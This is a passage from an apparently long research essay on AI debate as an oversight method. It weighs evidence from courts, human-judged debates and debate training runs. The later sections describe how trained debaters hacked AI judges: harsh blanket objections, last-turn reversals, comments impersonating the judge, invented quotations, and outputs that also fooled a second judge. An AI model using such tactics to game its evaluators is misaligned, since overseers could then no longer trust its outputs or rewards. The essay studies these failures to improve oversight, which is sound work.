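| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Consultancy affected them differently, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer easily changed the minds of mainstream judges who had started with the right one. Only 40% of these judges still had the right answer at the end, compared with 61% of sceptics in the same position. Perhaps people who trust scientific sources also trust an adviser who cites them. The two groups started within a few points of each other, so holding the better-supported general view did little to help people judge a particular claim.

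Debate judges were also less overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.231, while consultancy judges scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50%.

Carro and colleagues removed the hidden document. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies that few people know well, such as exascale computers and "mirror" molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides from its own knowledge, and the non-expert judges agreed not to look anything up. About half of them began with a false general belief about the technology, for instance that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

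In one of these debates, the first debater argued, correctly, that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The second argued, falsely, that the government had paid for exploratory research and then dropped the idea. The first cited Concorde's commercial service, and the second replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The judge had no quotation to check and had to decide which debater to believe.

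The project collected 507 human judgements over five experiments. In the main result, the accuracy of 92 people who each judged one debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, the accuracy of 80 people fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

How often people changed their minds is more informative than these averages. Debate mostly changed the minds of judges who started out wrong. Of those 54 judges, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who started out right (11%) switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, judges who started out right were about as likely to switch (44%) as those who started out wrong (41%).

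The comparison of final accuracies is less certain. Debate ended nine points ahead of consultancy, but a 95% range calculated from the published counts runs from six points behind to 24 ahead. An accuracy of 57.6% is also poor in absolute terms. Judges who began with the false general belief improved greatly, from 20% to 44%, but remained below the 50% expected from guessing. The capability gap was real but narrow, since anyone with a search engine could have closed it in a minute. Carro and colleagues also note that no subject expert verified their statements.

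In two of the other experiments, judges discussed the debate in a group before giving a final answer, as jurors do. Among people who deliberated with each other, accuracy went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose by five points. Carro and colleagues also sorted judges of the same debate into groups of three after the fact. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. Individual judges in the experiments that supplied these groups were right 59% of the time. Voting may therefore have added a few points, but with only 72 groups the difference could be chance.

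### Style, speaking order and self-reported expertise

Liu and colleagues asked 369 people to each judge one debate about one of four detective stories. AI debaters with access to the story accused different suspects over six fixed turns, and the judge had to name the culprit. The correct answer was the story's own solution. Judges again could not read the text and saw only the debate, but this time they had no marked quotations and could not ask questions.

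In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias. One version repeated a fact from the opening statement as an anchor. Others put ordinary evidence into legal or forensic jargon, relied on a logical fallacy, or were simply longer. Each manipulation favoured the side accusing the real culprit in half of the debates and the side accusing an innocent suspect in the other half.

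The manipulations moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% range of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four types ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant on its own. The longer version contained an extra supporting reason with its own facts, so a judge who found it more convincing may not have been making a mistake.

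Before showing the manipulated debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if the manipulation moved at least one AI judge toward the manipulated side and moved none away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of arguments chosen for their influence, and a typical piece of jargon or padding might have a smaller effect. This is limited reassurance for developers, because training would also select arguments for their influence.

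Judges learned very little from these debates, whatever their style. They were right about 52% of the time overall, ranging from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. This gap may have come from differences between the stories, because the speaking order never changed within a story and the debater accusing the real culprit happened to speak first in the two easiest ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order.

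The participants also rated their experience of judging debates and of taking part in them, and their familiarity with detective puzzles and with the bias used in their debate. None of these ratings predicted higher accuracy. People very familiar with detective puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity, but this difference was barely statistically significant and was one of several comparisons.

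Knowing a bias by name gave no detectable protection against it. Each extra point of familiarity on a seven-point scale left the estimated odds of siding with the manipulated debater unchanged, with a 95% range from 13% lower to 14% higher. Over the whole scale, that range allows the odds to halve or double, so the study rules out only a strong effect. Participants also rated their own familiarity, and people who feel familiar with a bias may not be good at spotting it.

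Few participants noticed the manipulation. About 55% reported some bias in the manipulated debates, and 49% did in the unmanipulated ones. The 30% who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%). But participants answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, so some of these people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

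Even so, the people who identified the manipulated side were about as accurate as the others (52% against 51%). The manipulated side was right half the time, so marking it down for its style hurt a judge's accuracy as often as it helped. To do better, a judge would have had to ignore the style and weigh the evidence. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave other explanations, but most of those who cited physical evidence were judging one of the two easiest stories.

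These experiments suggest that some judges are better than others, but they don't show how a developer could train or find better judges. None of the five research teams trained a random half of its judges and compared them with the rest. None recruited people with an outstanding record of judgement, although Irving and Askell had proposed this.

### AI models in place of human judges

Researchers cannot easily change a person's ability, so several groups have varied the ability of an AI judge instead. When the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, the results resemble those for people. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were right 76% of the time after debate and 54% after consultancy.

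The results are mixed when the judge can see everything the debaters see. A study led by Zachary Kenton (2024) tested weak AI judges on mathematics, programming and other subjects. According to Carro and colleagues, debate with no hidden text helped little compared with letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Elasky and colleagues describe a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared ways of supervising a stronger system in four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given difference in strength, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

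Elasky and colleagues looked for what determines whether debate succeeds. A weaker model judged a strong model's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, with or without a critic. Debate beat open consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs.

The judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict which pairs would benefit. One judge could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone and still gained 14 points from the critic, while another could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objection. The judges that did not benefit checked less once a critic had spoken and only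 summarised the disagreement. This explanation is promising but needs more testing, because it is based on only five pairs.

A weaker judge may also need a longer debate. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues weakened an AI judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts improved when the critic replied to the solver, and again when the solver answered the critic. The solver's second turn made no difference to the normal judge's verdicts. But with the same number of turns, the weakened judge was still much less reliable than the normal one.

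These findings fit loosely with Irving and Askell's conjecture that debate needs a judge above some threshold. They also suggest that the habit of checking claims puts a judge above it. But there are good reasons not to apply the results to people.

AI judges can often answer the questions correctly without a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time on Carro and colleagues' questions before any debate, while the study's human judges were close to chance. After debate, the model's accuracy was 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. People judging debates on the same set of questions improved. To make the models more like people, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a false belief but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Those models' answers may reflect how they follow instructions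 more than whether the debate persuaded them.

AI judges also make different mistakes from people. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same debates as their human participants. The model and the people were each right about 70% of the time, and they agreed on 68% of verdicts. Two judges with that accuracy whose mistakes were unrelated would agree on 58%, so the model shared only some of the human errors. Giving the AI judges the participants' demographic details and beliefs raised their accuracy to as much as 78.5%, well above that of the people they were imitating. A developer who used such imitations to predict how people would judge would therefore overestimate people's accuracy.

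Finally, turning off a model's reasoning only crudely approximates differences among people. A tired or untrained person still reasons, and a course in statistics teaches specific skills. AI judges are useful for testing debate formats cheaply, but experiments with them cannot settle which people to hire as judges or how to train those people.

### Beside the evidence from courts

Neither the research on courts nor the research on AI debates gives much evidence that experience improves judging. Appeal records mostly failed to show that experienced or specialist judges make fewer errors, and longer-serving Florida judges did no better on the reasoning test. Liu and colleagues also found no benefit from experience. The appeal records don't establish which decisions were correct. Liu and colleagues had correct answers to compare against, but they relied on people's descriptions of themselves.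 Because these weaknesses differ, the agreement gives the finding some support. A developer should at least not choose debate judges by their years of experience or their own account of their skill.

Trial judges who knew they had to ignore a settlement demand still let it change their awards. Similarly, debate judges who knew about a bias were no better at resisting it. The comparison is loose, because nobody warned the debate judges about a particular argument before they voted. Anchoring is well established in trial judges who set a figure, but its effect on debate judges, who pick a side, is uncertain. Liu and colleagues estimated that effect at 9.2 points, with a range from 2.4 points in the opposite direction to 20.4.

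Findings from jury research and AI debate experiments differ most clearly on how an opponent affects a layperson's judgement. Levett and Kovera's mock jurors became more sceptical of all the expert testimony when they heard an opposing expert, and no better at noticing flaws. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges who started out right changed their minds far less often than those who started out wrong. If debate had affected them as it affected the jurors, both groups would have changed their minds about as often. The chance to ask questions cannot explain the difference, because these judges read a finished debate. The task may explain it, since the jurors had to recognise a flaw in a scientific method, whereas the debate judges had to decide between two accounts of what had happened. Many questions about AI safety are more like the jurors' task.

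Evidence is mixed on how much prior beliefs affect people's judgments. Kahan and colleagues found that legal training kept judges' values from influencing their legal reasoning but not their views on other subjects. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people with opposed beliefs reached about the same accuracy after the debates without any training, although the study could have missed a moderate difference. In Carro and colleagues' study, people with false beliefs were much less accurate than the others after the debates.

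In both courts and these experiments, the body of facts is also complete before the argument begins, which may not be true when debate is used as intended. The table compares the experiments.

| Questions | Debaters' advantage | What the judge could rely on | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories, human debaters | Hidden story | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% |
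| Science-fiction stories, GPT-4-Turbo | Hidden story | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | Sources and general knowledge | Citations | 70% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar technologies, Claude Opus 4.5 | General knowledge | Nothing beyond the arguments | 58% | 49% |
| Detective stories, AI debaters | Hidden story | Debaters' instructions not to invent facts | 52% | Not tested |

Judges were about ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy in the four experiments that tested both, except with GPT-4's debates in 2023. Accuracy varied far more between experiments than this difference did, and it was highest where judges could trust the quotations. The questions, judges and formats also differed, so verified quotations may not be the cause, but the pattern fits Milgrom and Roberts's model. Verified quotations resemble trial exhibits, in that lawyers can choose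 which exhibits to present but can't rewrite them.

Three of the five experiments asked questions about a story that contained the answer, and a fourth used published articles. The questions about technology could be answered from any good reference work. None of the judges could order a new test, although a judge in a developer's debate might be able to.

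## Experiments that train AI systems on a judge's verdicts

None of the people who judged debates about stories, masks and supersonic aircraft faced debaters that had trained on their verdicts. Debate training gives debaters far more verdicts to learn from than a lawyer can collect. A lawyer who appears before the same trial judge 50 times has 50 outcomes to learn from, each with different facts and opponents. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran 512 debates in each training step, so 100 steps gave the debaters 51,200 verdicts from one AI judge, for about $250.

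Suppose that some type of argument always fools a judge and turns up by chance in 2% of cases. A lawyer who argued 50 cases before that judge would see it work about once, and might credit the win to something else. AI debaters trained on 50,000 of the judge's verdicts would see it work about a thousand times. Court studies measure how judges cope with advocates who know little about the judges' weaknesses, so they can't show what would happen if every advocate knew those weaknesses well.

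Under the 2018 proposal, debaters would mostly train against a model of the human judge, and this model would make some mistakes that people wouldn't. If the debaters find an argument that fools only the model, the developer can catch it by showing a sample of debates to people. An argument that fools both the model and people would pass this check.

### Random mistakes and a blind spot

Suppose two people, Ruth and Sam, judge debates about mathematics. Ruth is right in 98% of ordinary debates. She makes all her mistakes because she never notices when a calculation divides by zero, a trick that can make a false equation look proven. Before training, debaters with a wrong answer use the trick 2% of the time. Sam is wrong in 10% of debates, at random, whatever the debaters say. Suppose also that each round of training against Ruth multiplies the odds of a debater using the trick by 1.5.

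| Rounds of training | Wrong side uses the trick against Ruth | Ruth's accuracy | Sam's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | 13% | 87% | 90% |
| 10 | 54% | 46% | 90% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% | 90% |

A developer who tested both judges before training would choose Ruth and end up with a judge who almost always rewards the wrong side. If the debaters could choose their own answers, they would learn to choose false ones, because a false answer backed by the trick always beats a true one. With Sam as judge, a true answer wins 90% of the time however long training goes on, so the debaters continue to have a reason to tell the truth.

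The developer can also correct Sam's mistakes by asking him more than once. If his errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts is right 97% of the time, and the majority of five 99%. Asking Ruth again doesn't help, because she would give the same wrong verdict each time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) makes the same distinction. It treats a person as a source of answers that vary by chance, so a protocol can overcome random errors by sampling enough answers, but it also has to withstand systematic errors. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how to decide the size of the error to allow for. That is hard to decide when the errors that matter most are on questions nobody can check.

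Real judges make both kinds of mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar problem when AI systems do safety research: optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

### Whether an opponent can close the gap

Eli Tyre's post *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, which summarises a conversation with John Wentworth, argues that sufficiently skilled debaters will exploit any difference between what is true and what is persuasive. The post compares debate to an efficient market. Competition drives the price of a lollipop down to what it costs to make, but if customers expect three times as much pleasure from each lollipop as they get, the market will efficiently supply too many. Likewise, competition between debaters produces the most persuasive arguments available, which may not be the true ones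 if the judge is biased.

Tyre adds that a false claim can be short and attractive while its refutation is as long as a small textbook, and that length gives the dishonest side more to attack. A commenter replied that long arguments deserve more suspicion because each step might be wrong. That suspicion is reasonable on average, but it doesn't help an honest debater whose true answer needs a long argument.

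The market comparison leaves out the opponent's incentive to correct the judge. A sweet seller gains little by telling customers that lollipops will disappoint them, since they may then buy nothing. In a zero-sum debate, a debater who exposes the other side's trick gains whatever the trick would have won. The developer trains both debaters, so each should learn to expose tricks as quickly as the other learns to use them. If Ruth saw the mistake 95% of the time when the opponent pointed out the division by zero, the trick would win only 5% of debates and training would discourage it.

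However, some biases persist even after they are explained. For example, a settlement demand changed the trial judges' awards even though they had just read that they must ignore it. The opponent can also learn tricks of its own. Tyre concludes that debate is robust only if a person would never find a false argument more convincing than the correct reply. That condition is too strict, since a few exceptions might do little harm if they were rare and hard to find. Experiments can test whether training finds them.

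### Better answers from a judge who is getting worse

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained a model by having it debate itself about stories, and AI judges were more accurate when judging the trained debaters. The researchers assigned the answers the debaters defended, so the experiment could not show whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses itself.

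Wells and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics. One copy of a model, the proposer, solved a problem, and another copy, the critic, attacked the solution. A smaller model judged whether the solution was right. Over training, the proposer's solutions became more accurate. They improved more than without a critic, but less than when the researchers rewarded the proposer directly for correct answers.

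Meanwhile, the judge got much worse. After about 50 steps in the four-turn version, it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to say in its first turn that a solution looked correct, then denounce it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

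The proposer could keep improving because the training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that scored above their average. Suppose the critic's abuse cuts a correct solution's chance of winning from 90% to 30%, and a wrong solution's from 40% to 5%. The judge then rejects most correct solutions, but they still win more often than wrong ones, so the proposer learns to produce them. A judge can therefore have poor accuracy and still be useful for training, as long as correct solutions remain more likely to win than wrong ones.

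Wells and colleagues present these results as an illustration. The main comparison used a single random seed, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic. They suggest penalising the critic for spurious objections, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but they don't know whether these changes would make the protocol robust or only lead to subtler tricks. Prover-estimator debate, which has stronger theory behind it, may have similar trouble. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with it and reported misaligned incentives, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

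### A critic that protects the judge

Kenton and colleagues found a clearer benefit from including a critic. Without one, their solver soon learned to fool the judge, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training. The solver's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

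With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the peak accuracy lost by relying on the judge. The difference in peak accuracy is small, but with a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This matters more in practice, because a developer without the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

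Part of the delay may come from slower learning. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only half of each batch to train the solver to write solutions. Slower learning would postpone hacking even if the critic contributed nothing.

The critic helped only after the researchers restricted it. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained with current methods will exploit the judge's weaknesses by default unless something restrains them. The researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did so. Against a weakened judge, it invented quotations from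 the solution. Software that checks quotations, like the kind used in the human experiments, would catch the invented quotations.

Another of their tests bears on the hope that an opponent can always expose a trick. They rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned this only slowly, although a similar critic had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, which suggests that convincing this judge of the truth was harder than knowing it.

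Kenton and colleagues also found that debaters can learn a judge's weaknesses more easily than the subject. When they trained on a fifth of the data, skill at mathematics carried over to new problems much less well, but skill at pleasing the judge was barely affected. They suggest that a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Ruth's example is similar, since one trick works everywhere.

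### How much training the opponent adds

One experiment suggests that having a critic matters more than training it. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026), researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and selected those the judge preferred, which imitates training without changing the model. On programming problems, the selected solutions were more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, but also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference.

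Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary trials in which a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. The two results may be compatible, because choosing among 50 existing solutions puts much less pressure on a judge than full training does, and it can't turn up a trick that the model would almost never try. The Arcadia Alignment experiments also used only 28 problems.

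A 2026 version of the pixel game from the original debate proposal varied the judge instead. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw four of the 36 squares in a picture, chosen by a program to make it accept a certain answer. When the judge stayed fixed and the program had no opponent, the program's answers became less accurate as it got better at choosing squares, by 3.1% to 22.8% depending on the images. With an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly level and never rose much above its level when the program chose squares at random.

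When the experimenters kept retraining the judge, a classifier, on the squares that the programs chose, a single adviser did about as well as two debaters. This suggests that a second debater helps less when the judge learns the debaters' tricks as fast as they develop them. But the experimenters retrained the classifier with the true label of every picture. Developers don't have the correct answers to the questions they most want to ask, and people may not unlearn a bias as readily as a classifier does.

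Elasky and colleagues didn't train any debaters, but they measured how good the rewards from a debate would be. In the three pairs of models that benefited, a critic cut the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong solution does more harm in training, because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. The trained critics in the experiment by Wells and colleagues pushed their judge toward rejecting correct solutions rather than accepting wrong ones, which may be another reason the proposer kept improving.

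In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and reported that debate helps only judges above some threshold of capability. This fits Irving and Askell's conjecture, but the judges faced untrained debaters.

### Stronger judges and more judges

Using a more capable judge may not prevent hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with judges that reason before they answer. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored well even with a separate, stronger judge, but they did so by learning to produce adversarial outputs. These outputs also raised their scores on Arena-Hard, a widely used test that relies on an AI judge. A developer who uses a second judge to check for hacking may therefore miss it, because the same outputs can fool both judges.

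Voudouris and colleagues examine this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. As Carro and colleagues describe their argument, the danger depends on how a judge does on the worst claims a debater could steer the debate toward, which an average over typical claims doesn't measure. The paper proposes juries as a remedy, but even a large jury won't help if its members share a bias. Three copies of Ruth would all accept a division by zero, for example, whereas three judges with different blind spots would outvote any trick that fools only one of them.

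Carro and colleagues tried this with AI judges, some of them instructed to hold a false belief. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels, whose seven judges came from a pool of five models. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that drop could be due to chance. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the mixture of models. Nobody had trained the debaters against either kind of panel, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit would last under training.

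AI judges seem easy to sway. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* describes a study by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, who had AI advocates argue cases based on real court evidence before 20 AI systems. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most uneven contests. These figures don't measure how often the judges were wrong, since a stronger advocate may have found better arguments. They also don't measure how persuadable human judges are.

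The training experiments described here also used AI judges. The closest evidence about people comes from Liu and colleagues, who moved human verdicts by 8.6 points with manipulated arguments, without training on those people's verdicts. Training on human verdicts might produce more persuasive arguments, or people might notice repeated tricks that a fixed model would never detect.

### What accuracy in court can say

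Even if researchers knew the right answer in every trial, a trial judge's accuracy would be an average over the arguments that lawyers happened to make. Training an AI system on a judge's verdicts shifts the arguments toward those the judge handles worst. Ruth's 98% correctly measured how she judged ordinary debates, but it did not predict what happened later.

High accuracy in court would still show that a judge can follow ordinary arguments. A judge who can't do that gives debaters no reason to be right, even at the start of training. But accuracy in court can't show which of two good judges would be better for training debaters. A course that raised Ruth's accuracy on ordinary arguments would help less than spending ten minutes teaching her to look for division by zero.

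The pattern of a judge's mistakes is more informative than their number. Suppose two judges are each right in 90% of the same debates. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 1% of debates. If both are wrong in 8%, something about those debates may mislead them, and a debater could learn what it is, or the questions might just be harder. Either way, the developer would know which debates to examine. Court records seldom contain the correct answers needed for this comparison.

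The direct test would be to train debaters against a particular judge on questions with known answers, and measure the judge's accuracy before and after. This would be expensive with human judges, because 51,200 verdicts at five minutes each would take one person more than two years of full-time work. A cheaper test would be to pay people, or reward a model, for finding arguments that make a judge choose the wrong answer, and then try the same arguments on new questions. If an argument keeps working, the judge has a weakness, even if the judge is right almost all the time.
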